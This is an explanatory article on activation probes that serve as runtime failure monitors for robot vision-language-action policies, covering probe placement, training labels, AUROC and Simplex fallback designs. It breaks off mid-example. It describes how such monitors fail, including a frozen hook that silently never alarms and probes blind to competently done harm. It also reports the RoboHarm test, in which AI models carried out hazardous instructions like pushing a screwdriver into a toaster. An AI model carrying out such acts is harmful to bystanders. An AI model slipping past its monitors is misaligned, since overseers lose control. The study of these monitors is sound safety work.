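# Activation probes as runtime safety monitors for robots

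## What an internal safety monitor is and where it sits in a robot

An activation probe is a small statistical model that estimates one quantity from the internal computations of a larger neural network. In robotics, the larger network controls an arm or a whole machine, and the quantity is usually the risk that the current attempt at a task will fail. Together with a threshold and an alarm rule, the probe forms a runtime monitor, which runs while the robot works and can trigger a stop, a correction or a handover to another controller. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns arms that pick up, stack or pour things on a table. Most of the probes are trained on failed tasks rather than on harm to people.

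### One control cycle

In robotics, the policy is the network that turns camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), such as OpenVLA and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text, and training it further on recordings of robots at work.

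Take an arm with the instruction to put a knife in a bowl, one of six real-world tasks that Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues used in *Progress Probes P²* (2026). The cycle runs roughly as *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, sets it out. The policy receives an observation: the camera images, the instruction and the current state of the robot. The software cuts this into tokens, small pieces of image or text that each become a vector of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. In a transformer, the type of network under many VLAs, each layer adds an adjustment to what reaches it:

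zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the activation at layer i and fᵢ is that layer's computation. The end of the network converts the last activations into an action chunk, a plan of H actions for the next H time steps. In some VLAs, a separate part called the action expert does this conversion and produces continuous motor commands. The arm carries out the first H′ actions of the chunk, then the cameras take new images and the policy computes a new chunk.

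Chunk length affects how quickly a probe can detect a problem, because the probe gets new activations only when the network runs. If a policy plans 50 actions, the arm executes 25 of them, and the motors take 50 commands a second, the network processes a new image every half-second. The probe can't detect anything that happens on the table in between until the network runs again.

The probe attaches between the layers and the output. During each call the software copies the activation at a chosen layer, condenses it into one vector z (for instance by averaging over the tokens) and passes that vector to the probe. The simplest probe is linear:

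s = w·z + b

This is a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w, plus a constant b. Bhardwaj and colleagues fit about 2,000 of these parameters on top of a vision-language backbone with 3 billion. They keep the policy frozen, so the probe doesn't change how the arm moves until it raises an alarm.

The probe outputs a number. The monitor converts it into a risk score and alerts the robot's controller if the score exceeds a threshold. In *SAFE*, the task then aborts or a person takes over. Because the activations exist before the chunk does, the alarm can in principle arrive before the arm executes any of the suspect chunk.

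The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). The paper fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because they measure the network without changing it. On handwritten digits, even layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore extract information that the network never learned to use. An accurate failure probe is good enough for raising alarms, but its accuracy alone does not establish that a policy has what *SAFE* calls "high-level knowledge" of its own failure.

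### Episodes, false alarms and AUROC

Researchers test a monitor on episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time limit, and each one gets a label for its outcome. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm at any time. This is a strict measure because a monitor that checks its score 60 times in a successful episode has 60 chances to raise a false alarm.

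A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms on successful episodes, so researchers also want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. They usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe gives three failed episodes the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four successful ones 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a failure and a success. The failures at 0.9 and 0.6 each outscore all four successes, and the failure at 0.4 outscores three. The failure scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

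A monitor on a working robot still needs an alarm threshold. At 0.35, this monitor catches all three failures but interrupts one in four successes, a false-alarm rate of 25%. At 0.55, it interrupts no successes but misses one failure. AUROC is the same at both thresholds.

An episode-level figure can also hide when the warning came. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the highest score over the whole run for theirs. This is a natural choice, but it gives a probe that peaks after the cup has broken as much credit as one that peaks before the gripper lets go.

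### Images, activations or actions

Bhardwaj and colleagues sort monitors by whether they read the camera images, the policy's proposed actions, or the activations in between, as probes do. One component of FIPER, a failure predictor from 2025, uses the images to measure how unfamiliar the current view is. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates task progress from video. STAC reads the proposed actions and checks whether successive plans agree, and another component of FIPER measures how uncertain the planned motion is.

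A monitor that reads only images has no access to the robot's next motion, and one that reads only actions can fail to flag a plan that is steady but wrong. The intuitive reason to read activations is that they combine the scene, the instruction and the beginnings of the plan.

Alain and Bengio make that case more carefully. By the data processing inequality, a rule of information theory, a chain X → Y → Z satisfies I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the information two variables share. A deeper layer therefore never holds more information about the scene than the image did. Depth changes how easily a simple classifier can extract that information. In ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they measured.

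The same rule applies to robots, so a probe cannot detect what the policy's own visual processing discards. Bhardwaj and colleagues may have met this limit when their robot arm poured coffee beans. A spill can occupy a very small part of the image, and they suspect that the activations did not change enough to give a strong signal. A monitor with its own camera and network would at least tend to fail for different reasons than the policy does.

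### Failure and danger

A probe trained on task outcomes can predict failure correctly and still miss harm. If a small child asks for a knife and the arm places it in the child's hand, the probe should give a low score because the task has succeeded. It should give a high score when the gripper closes beside a sponge, lifts nothing and runs out of time, even though this failure harms nobody.

Bhardwaj and colleagues label an episode 1 if the policy reaches a successful state within the time limit and 0 otherwise. For the knife task, success means that the knife ends up in the bowl, whether or not someone's fingers were in the way.

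RoboHarm, a 2026 test on real robot arms, shows that a robot can succeed at a task and still act unsafely. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, gave three AI models five hazardous instructions, twenty times each. One instruction was to push a screwdriver into a toaster. According to the Czech public television report *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* (ČT24), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed this in six of its twenty attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in seven. In the rest, the robot tried but fumbled. An outcome label would mark the fumbled attempts as failures and the completed ones as successes, which is the reverse of what a safety monitor needs.

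MolmoAct2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns images and instructions directly into motion, finished only six of its 100 attempts. It produces no text, so the testers could not tell whether it had declined or failed. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same test, notes that a robot which does not complete a dangerous act has not necessarily recognised the danger. RoboHarm was small, with five staged situations and one wording for each, so its counts are weak evidence of how often ordinary robots would do harm. But they do show that a clumsy robot can appear cautious, and that clumsiness will prevent less harm as robots become more skilful.

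Some failures are also dangerous, such as dropping a pan of hot oil, and *SAFE* argues for failure detection partly because minor errors can create hazardous conditions. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. A failure probe may catch some of those accidents, but it offers little protection against harm that a robot does competently. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safety to slices of Swiss cheese, each an imperfect barrier, and a failure probe is best understood as another such layer.

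### Where the idea came from

The idea of letting a simple component overrule a complex one predates VLAs. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described such a design, called Simplex, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a dissertation supervised by Sha, Crenshaw (2008) summarises Simplex as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep learning. It describes a capable controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller with lower performance, and a monitor that selects which one is in control.

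*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the logic with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program without letting it alter the items, then do a quick check that its output is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

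It may not be possible to check a motor command for correctness in this way. Simplex instead checks whether the command would leave the system within its stability margin, and rejects the command if it might not. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary controller built on the older control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

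An activation probe can take the monitor's place in this design, but it bases the decision on a learned estimate instead of a physical criterion. Sha's guarantee depends on that physical criterion and on a verified simple controller, and an arm in a cluttered kitchen may have no fallback controller known to be safe from its current position.

An early monitor that read activations came out of research on automated driving. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training images through a trained network again and stored which neurons in a late layer were on for each correctly classified image. At runtime, the monitor warned when a new pattern differed from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a threshold of γ neurons. They tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs, and on one that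 picks out the car in front on a highway.

The digit network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With γ = 0, the monitor warned on 7.66% of all images, and 10.70% of those warnings were for real mistakes. With γ = 2, it warned on only 0.6% of images, and 31.66% of those warnings were right. These rates imply that the monitor caught about 69% of the network's mistakes with γ = 0, but only about 16% with γ = 2. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a later variant that stores each neuron's lowest and highest values instead of the on-off pattern.

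Monitors of this type detect novelty and need no examples of failure. Probes that learn from labelled examples have been studied separately in language models. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The classifier worked, but according to *Truth is Universal* (2024), it had been trained only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated ones. Linear classifiers trained on both kinds of statement about one topic did generalize to other topics. A robot probe may likewise learn to detect something that merely accompanies failure in its training episodes, and testing it on similar episodes will not reveal the mistake.

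Developers nevertheless turned probes from diagnostic tools into active safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists misuse monitoring in production among the current uses of probes.

### Why VLAs made it attractive

VLAs often fail on tasks for which nobody has prepared a detector. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80–90% on training tasks and 30–60% on unseen ones. Most earlier detectors covered a single task each, and nobody can collect failures in advance for every instruction a general-purpose robot might receive. Novelty detection, as used by Cheng and colleagues, doesn't solve the problem either, because a VLA is supposed to handle new situations, and a monitor that treats every new situation as a failure would stop it too often. A probe that detects signs of failure common to many tasks would avoid both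 problems, if such signs exist.

A probe also adds little computation, because it reads activations the policy already computes. On the same graphics card, the linear probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues took 0.026 milliseconds per reading, while Robometer took about 550 milliseconds, longer than the half-second cycle in the example above. The probe's figure excludes the policy's own computation, which the robot has to run anyway.

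## Reading the policy's activations

Probes differ in which layer they read, how they condense its output, and which model computes the score. *SAFE* is a useful main example because it applies the same method to three policies that produce actions in different ways: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST.

### From a forward pass to one vector

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Developers copy an activation during the pass by attaching a forward hook, a small function that receives a layer's output each time the layer runs. *SAFE* takes the output of the last layer, just before the policy converts it into actions.

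The shape of that output depends on the policy. OpenVLA and π0-FAST generate actions as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates words, so the last layer yields one vector per token. π0 uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action chunk over several steps. At each step, the network computes the direction in which to adjust the numbers, and its last layer yields one vector for every planned action. A chunk of 50 actions refined over 10 steps would give 500 vectors in a single call.

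The probe takes one vector of fixed length, so the software has to pool the policy's activation vectors. *SAFE* compares four methods: keep the first vector, keep the last, average them all, or join the first and last end to end. For π0, it chooses a method separately for pooling across the planned actions and across the refining steps. In simulation, the researchers kept whichever method gave the best AUROC on held-out episodes of the training tasks. On the real arm, they used the average.

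### Adding up scores or reading the sequence

Call the pooled vector at the t-th call eₜ. The first of the two readouts in *SAFE* is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network g with two layers and 256 hidden units. It scores each call separately, and the monitor adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so sₜ lies between 0 and t. With yᵢ = 1 for a failed episode i and 0 for a successful one, training minimises

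L = Σᵢ [ yᵢ Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − yᵢ) Σₜ sₜ ]

This pushes the total towards its maximum in failed episodes and towards zero in successful ones. Suppose the MLP outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 over four calls. The running totals are 0.1, 0.3, 1.1 and 2.0. If the episode failed, the loss is 0.9 + 1.7 + 1.9 + 2.0 = 6.5, and if it succeeded, the loss is 3.5. The first output counts towards all four totals and the last towards only one, so the loss weights earlier calls more heavily. This favours early alarms, but it also trains the probe to give high scores before anything has gone wrong.

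Another weakness of a running total is that it can grow simply because time passes. In LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, a successful episode stops when the robot finishes, while a failed one runs to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would separate the two perfectly. To remove this advantage, *SAFE* scores all episodes of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

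The second readout is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which keeps a running state of 256 numbers and updates it at each call:

sₜ = σ(LSTM(e₁, …, eₜ))

Its score stays between 0 and 1. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, which *SAFE* prints without the minus sign that minimisation requires:

L = − Σᵢ Σₜ [ yᵢ log sₜ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − sₜ) ]

This loss penalizes confident mistakes most. At one step of a failed episode, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

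If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the MLP's total still includes whatever the drop added, while the LSTM's score can fall. The MLP's total also doesn't depend on order, so a slip before a good grasp and a slip after one add up to the same number, though an LSTM can in principle learn to distinguish them.

### The "failure zone"

*SAFE* is based on the hypothesis that failures in different tasks produce similar features inside the network. Its main evidence is a plot of π0-FAST's features on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Although t-SNE was not given the outcomes, it placed failed episodes from different tasks in one region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one example, the features entered this region only after the robot dropped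 a pot.

According to the appendix, in most of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO, its actions became unstable and the arm swung into odd positions, out of the camera's view. The zone may therefore reflect this flailing more than failure in general. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake in place, and its failures formed small clusters scattered across the plot. *SAFE* still learned to separate them from successes, so a probe doesn't need failures to fall in a single zone.

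On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, the plot showed no clear separation. The researchers suspect that the failures there were too varied to share a meaning. The best AUROC on unseen tasks was only 0.64. The evidence for a shared failure zone is limited to some policies on some tasks, and it is weakest on the real arm, where a monitor would matter most.

### Other places to read

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from the vision-language backbone instead of the end of the network. Its probe, VLA-TuG, reads activations from layer 18 in π0.5 and layer 16 in GR00T-N1.7, an NVIDIA policy. The tokens of the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction are averaged separately, and the three averages, of 2,048 numbers each, are joined into a vector of 6,144.

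Separate averages preserve information that a single average would blur. Suppose a slipping object changes 5 tokens out of 500. Averaging all 500 shrinks the change to a hundredth of its size. If those 5 are among 100 tokens from the wrist camera, and those 100 are averaged separately, the change shrinks only to a twentieth. Bhardwaj and colleagues average over all tokens at once, which might partly explain why their probe had trouble with spilled coffee beans.

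Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, reads the action expert of SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters. A hook records the output of the attention block in layer 15, which has 720 numbers per token, and the software averages these over the action chunk. The probe therefore reads part of the adjustment that the layer adds, not the full activation. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) also reads a component, in this case selected feedforward states. The feedforward part processes each token separately, after attention has mixed information between tokens.

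| Probe | Policy | Where it reads | Pooling | Numbers per reading | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | Last layer before the actions | First, last, average, or first and last joined | Depends on the policy | MLP or LSTM |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | π0.5 | Vision-language backbone | One average over all tokens | About 2,000 | Linear |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 | Backbone layer 18 or 16 | One average per camera and one for the instruction | 6,144 | LSTM with small MLPs |
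| Chen | SmolVLA | Action expert, layer 15 | Average over the action chunk | 720 | MLP |

None of these papers establishes the best place to read activations. They use different policies and tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly. Podolinsky and colleagues state that they did not systematically analyse the choice of layer, and *SAFE* leaves combining several layers to future work.

There is some evidence that the answer depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found useful failure signals in π0.5's action expert. They trained probes to read the direction of the next movement and the state of the gripper, then used summaries of those probes' outputs to predict failure. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal, and the gripper probe was weaker.

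Probes for danger may work better on the backbone than on the action expert. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) showed VLAs videos of safety-critical situations and found stronger internal responses in the vision and language backbones than in the part that generates actions. The responses also varied with ordinary visual changes and with how far the video had progressed, and the paper warns that an unusual activation does not prove that the model recognised a danger. But if the signal does weaken in later layers, a probe on the action expert could miss a hazard that was detectable a few layers earlier.

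### The hook error in *AEGIS*

A hook can also capture the wrong activations without causing an error. Chen first attached the hook to a layer of SmolVLA's vision encoder, the part that converts camera images into tokens. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

The hook had captured a cached tensor that stayed the same while the robot moved, so the probe gave every episode the same score. Every failure therefore tied with every success, and because AUROC counts a tie as half a win, the result was exactly 0.50. Chen moved the hook to layer 15 of the action expert, and in the main experiment the new probe reached 0.764 using only the first 30% of each episode.

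The first probe never received live vision features, which is enough to explain its result. The fix changed both the probe's location and whether its data were live, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that only action features contain a warning of failure.

Chen now checks that the captured values vary from step to step, with a standard deviation above 0.05. This check seems worth running on a working robot too, not only during development. If the monitor's input is frozen and its score is low, it never raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate would be zero, and to an operator it would look like a monitor on a robot that never has trouble.

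### Linear, MLP and recurrent readouts

A linear probe draws one flat boundary through the space of activations. That works if failures lie mostly on one side, but may not if they form scattered clusters, as OpenVLA's do. An MLP can draw a curved boundary, and an LSTM can also use the order of events.

More flexible probes can more easily fit accidents of the training data, and these probes have few episodes to learn from. On LIBERO-10, *SAFE* trains on 60% of the 50 episodes from each of seven tasks, or 210 episodes. Even a linear probe can overfit with this little data. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points into any two groups, provided the points don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. If each episode were a single vector of 720 numbers, a linear probe could fit 210 random labels perfectly. Good results on the training episodes are therefore very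 weak evidence that a probe will work on new ones.

*SAFE* deals with this by limiting its readouts to one or two layers and penalising large weights. Yang and Mokalla checked this more directly by training comparison probes on random labels, and found that meaningful movement labels were important for the signal.

The measured differences between readouts are small and inconsistent. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks in *SAFE*, the MLP had an AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks and the LSTM 0.77. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt both on their own data and counted an alarm as correct only if it came at or before the failure onset. The LSTM scored higher on familiar tasks in all six of their settings, but on unseen tasks each readout scored higher in three. Reading the sequence seems to help the probe learn how familiar tasks fail, but what it learns doesn't reliably carry over to unseen ones.

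Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their linear probe did about as well as more complex readouts on unseen simulated tasks, scoring 0.900 against 0.896 for the MLP and 0.859 for the LSTM. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because the linear probe also predicts something different from the other two. It estimates how much of the task remains, and the monitor compares that estimate with the time elapsed. The elapsed time also gives the monitor information about timing that the probe itself lacks.

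The readouts differ more in timing. In the same simulations, the first alarm in a failed episode came on average 53% of the way through for the LSTM, 60% for the linear probe and 75% for the MLP. The MLP may be later because its total takes time to build up. The researchers set the linear probe's threshold by a different procedure, so its timing can't be fairly compared with that of the other two.

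Size is rarely a reason to prefer one readout over another. VLA-TuG's LSTM probe has 6.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the policy it monitors. Roughly 6.3 million of them connect the 6,144 inputs to the LSTM, so the pooling method affects the probe's size far more than the number of layers does. Chen's MLP, with 720 inputs, has only about 185,000 parameters. One diagram caption in *AEGIS* labels the probe a logistic regression, which would have 721 parameters. For a new policy with few recorded failures, a linear probe is a sensible first choice, and an LSTM is worth trying if the robot will mostly repeat known tasks.

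### Does training on robot actions help?

A VLA's activations might predict failure simply because the underlying vision-language model already represents images well. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by fitting the same kind of linear probe to four networks: π0.5; PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built; and two versions of Robometer, the video model that estimates task progress, with and without fine-tuning on the benchmark.

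The probe on π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.93 and the probe on PaliGemma 0.88. The probe on Robometer reached 0.81 after Robometer was fine-tuned and 0.61 before. The probes ranked similarly on how well they tracked progress in successful episodes. R², the share of variance explained, was 0.83 for π0.5, 0.69 for PaliGemma, and 0.76 and 0.63 for Robometer after and before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that learning to predict actions gives a network features that better reveal when an attempt is going wrong.

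The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. The researchers had fine-tuned π0.5, but not PaliGemma, on 5,000 recordings from the benchmark they tested on, so π0.5's familiarity with the scenes could account for some of the gap. Fine-tuned Robometer is a partial control because it was also trained on the benchmark's images without learning to act, but it was trained on far fewer recordings and is a different model. A better control would be to fine-tune PaliGemma on the same 5,000 recordings with the actions left out. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports an AUROC of 0.909 for its own probe in simulation.

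PaliGemma had never learned to control a robot, yet probing its activations gave almost nine-tenths of the advantage over guessing that probing π0.5's did (0.38 out of 0.43). Much of what this probe detects must therefore be visible in the scene, such as a block that is still on the table when it should be in the gripper. The probe is not mainly reading the policy's planned actions.

### Readable and used information

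A policy may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. *ProbeAct* (2026) gives a concrete example with OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA. In 300 simulated episodes with rearranged objects, the researchers used a probe to estimate the target object's position from the policy's hidden states, then compared the estimate with where the gripper first closed.

In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed ones, the gripper closed 34.9 cm from the object, while the probe's error was 10.4 cm according to the paper's table and 12.4 cm according to its text. The network held a much better estimate of the object's position than its movement reflected. *ProbeAct* concludes that the network still had the information needed for a correct grasp but failed to turn its features into the right motor commands. I think that goes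 a little too far if "correct grasp" is meant literally, because an error of 10 cm would miss most things on a table, and the probe's own error had tripled.

A probe can raise a useful alarm even if the policy doesn't use the information it detects, as long as that signal keeps accompanying failure when conditions change. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* reports a linear probe that separated the moments before a failure from other moments. The probe still worked without refitting when the researchers switched from blocking part of the camera's view to shaking the camera, so it is unlikely to have learned only to detect the blocked view. It could still be responding to poor image quality in general, or to how far the task had progressed. The paper notes that it did not test whether the activations give a monitor any information it couldn't get from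 the pixels.

Interventions can test whether the policy uses a signal. Instead of only reading the activation z, researchers change it along the probe's direction w and let the rest of the network run:

z′ = z + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push. If w encodes the object's position and the policy relies on it, the planned grasp should shift in the matching direction. A push of equal size in a random direction should not have the same effect. Researchers can also remove the component of z along w and see whether the policy gets worse at the task.

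If a large push disrupts the movement, the reason may only be that it took the activation far outside its normal range. If nothing happens, the policy may hold the same information in another layer or direction. Correcting the robot's motion from outside can't replace this test. In the demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, an alarm pauses the policy and a separate routine nudges the arm towards the target. This can rescue the task whether or not the policy ever used the signal that triggered the alarm.

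## Choosing what the probe is trained to predict

A probe learns to reproduce whatever label its developers attach to each activation, so the label determines what an alarm means. Suppose a robot has to put a carrot in a bowl. It grasps the carrot, carries it across the table and drops it beside the bowl at second 12. The developers could label second 5 a failure, because the attempt failed, or normal, because nothing had gone wrong yet. They could also ignore the outcome and train the probe to estimate how much of the task remains, or how far the situation departs from the training data.

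### The outcome of the whole episode

*SAFE* labels every step of a failed episode 1 and every step of a successful one 0, so second 5 gets a 1. This requires recordings of both successes and failures, but only one label per episode. A simulator can supply that label automatically, or a person can after a glance at the table.

Most of a failed episode may consist of correct actions, so labelling every step with the episode's outcome may mislabel those actions as failures. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, plotted the activations of OpenVLA and π0 from 500 simulated episodes each. Failures and successes overlapped heavily when they coloured each step by its episode's outcome, but separated more clearly when they relabelled the steps before the failure onset as successes.

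They also compared their method with a detector trained on uniform labels under otherwise identical settings. Uniform labels lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) by 19.4 percentage points on OpenVLA and 18.6 on π0. However, *SAFE*'s MLP, which also learns from uniform labels, scored only about 4 and 5 points below their method in the same paper. Much of the larger gap probably comes from how the comparison detector used the labels.

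An outcome probe typically errs by raising an alarm during a run that is still going well. At the first step, it can predict the outcome only from the scene and the instruction. For example, it may correctly learn that the robot often drops carrots that start near the table's edge. Its alarm then means that similar attempts often fail, which is useful to know but doesn't show that this attempt is going wrong.

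Park and colleagues found that in three of four settings, *SAFE*'s MLP raised its alarms after the failure began, on average, counting only the failures it caught. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, the delay was 27% of the episode's length. They blame the MLP's running total, whose training target rises with time no matter when the failure happens.

### Only the steps before the failure

A carrot lying beside the bowl is easy to recognise as a failure, but by then a warning is too late. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that training on such moments teaches a probe what a finished failure looks like instead of what precedes one. They marked the failure onset in every failed episode and compared four ways of labelling the steps around it. Two of the schemes treat a window of about 2.4 seconds before the onset separately. For a failed episode of 30 policy calls, with the onset at call 18 and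 a window of 6 calls, the labels are:

| Scheme | Calls 1–11 | Calls 12–18 | Calls 19–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 1 | 1 | Left out |
| Onset | 0 | 1 | Left out |
| Post-onset | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four schemes label every step of a successful episode 0. *SAFE* uses the trajectory scheme, and VLA-TuG uses the pre-onset scheme. The pre-onset scheme leaves out the steps after the onset because labeling them 1 would train the probe on failures that have already happened, and labeling them 0 would teach it that a dropped carrot is a sign of success.

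The researchers scored each scheme by the area under the curve of early detection rate against false-alarm rate, using only false-alarm rates up to 40% and scaling the result so that 100 is perfect. On LIBERO-X, a varied set of simulated tasks, they held out one whole skill at a time, such as stacking objects. The pre-onset scheme scored 39.0 on these unseen skills, the onset scheme 25.5, the trajectory scheme 21.6 and the post-onset scheme 17.0. When they held out individual tasks instead, the gaps were much smaller, with scores of 40.2, 39.9, 38.4 and 31.3 in the same order.

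The pre-onset and trajectory schemes give the most informative comparison because they differ only in whether they include the steps after the onset. Adding those steps cut the score on unseen skills by 45%. But the score counts every late alarm as a miss, so it is weak evidence of how well a post-onset probe would recognise failures that have already happened.

On LIBERO-10 the choice of label mattered less. With π0.5 on unseen tasks, the trajectory scheme scored 52.0 and the pre-onset scheme 47.9, well within the variation between data splits. The timing of the failures might explain this. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures the robot went for the wrong object, on average 5.8 seconds into the episode. If such an episode runs for 60 seconds, nine-tenths of its steps come after the onset and can outweigh the rest. On LIBERO-10, π0.5's failures mostly began 10 to 15 seconds into episodes that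 last at most about 26 seconds, so there were fewer post-onset steps to leave out.

The pre-onset scheme still labels second 5 a failure, a practice Park and colleagues criticise. The onset scheme avoids this by labelling the early steps normal, but it did worse on unseen skills. The two groups disagree partly because Podolinsky and colleagues want the alarm before the mistake, so that something can still prevent it, while Park and colleagues want it close to the mistake, so that it doesn't interrupt the robot needlessly. A pre-onset probe will tend to flag harmless movements that happened to come before failures in its training episodes. Those false alarms may be acceptable if the robot is carrying hot oil, but less so if it is carrying something harmless, such as a carrot.

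VLA-TuG also learns to predict which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a wrong destination. These extra labels made no consistent difference to how well it detected failures. They could make an alarm more informative, but on unseen tasks with the real arm, the probe's top prediction was right only 21.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of failure, compared with 20% for random guessing.

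### Finding the failure inside the episode

Hide-and-Seek, the method of Park and colleagues, tries to locate the failure without anyone marking the onset. It needs successes, failures and one outcome label per episode, just as *SAFE* does. It assumes that a failed episode contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful one. An LSTM scores every step from 0 to 1, and training compares only the highest scores of a failed and a successful episode:

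L = max(0, m − max s(failed) + max s(successful))

Here m is a margin, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose the scores in a failed episode are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, and the highest score in a successful one is 0.3. The loss is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. Training reduces the loss by raising the highest score in the failed episode and lowering the highest score in the successful one, wherever in each episode those scores occur.

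This leaves the other steps largely unconstrained, so a further loss shapes the curve within each failed episode. It treats the sharpest rise, here from 0.2 to 0.7, as a provisional onset. It adds a penalty unless the average score from that point on exceeds the average before it by another margin, which is 0.5 for π0. In the example, the averages are 0.8 and 0.15, a difference of 0.65, so there is no penalty.

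The provisional onset means little until the scores show some pattern, so the researchers add this loss only after 50 passes through the training data. Used alone, this loss gave a balanced accuracy of 0.579 with OpenVLA, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The loss that compares peaks gave 0.825 alone, and the two losses together gave 0.843.

With OpenVLA, the provisional onset came on average 41.7% of the way through failed episodes, and the onset GPT-5.2 marked from video came at 40.1%. These averages could be close even if many individual onsets were too early or too late, so the effect on accuracy is better evidence. When the probe was trained with GPT-5.2's onsets, balanced accuracy on unseen tasks barely changed for OpenVLA, from 0.834 to 0.836, and rose a little more for π0, from 0.892 to 0.924.

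Hide-and-Seek can learn to detect the most conspicuous difference between failures and successes, which may be a consequence of the mistake. If a robot usually freezes after dropping something, the freeze may be easier to separate from normal motion than the slip that caused it. The score did peak after the marked onset, by 11% of the episode's length with OpenVLA and 7% with π0. But an alarm can go off before the peak, and among the failures Hide-and-Seek caught, the average alarm came 2% to 8% of the episode's length before the onset.

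### Progress through the task

Bhardwaj and colleagues train their probe without any failures. Each step of a successful recording gets the label

ζ = 1 − t/T

where t is the time elapsed and T is the length of that recording. The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so it measures the share of the task that remains. Nobody has to watch the video, because the timestamps supply every label. The researchers used 300 successful recordings in simulation and 360 for the real arm, the latter taken from the data on which they had fine-tuned the policy.

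At runtime, the monitor compares the probe's estimate ζ̂ with the share that would remain in a run of average length μ:

s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule. Suppose successful runs last 20 seconds on average and the alarm threshold is 0.2. One robot works at the normal pace until it misses its grasp at second 10, then makes no further progress. Another works steadily but slowly and will succeed after 30 seconds. If the probe's estimates are perfect, the scores are:

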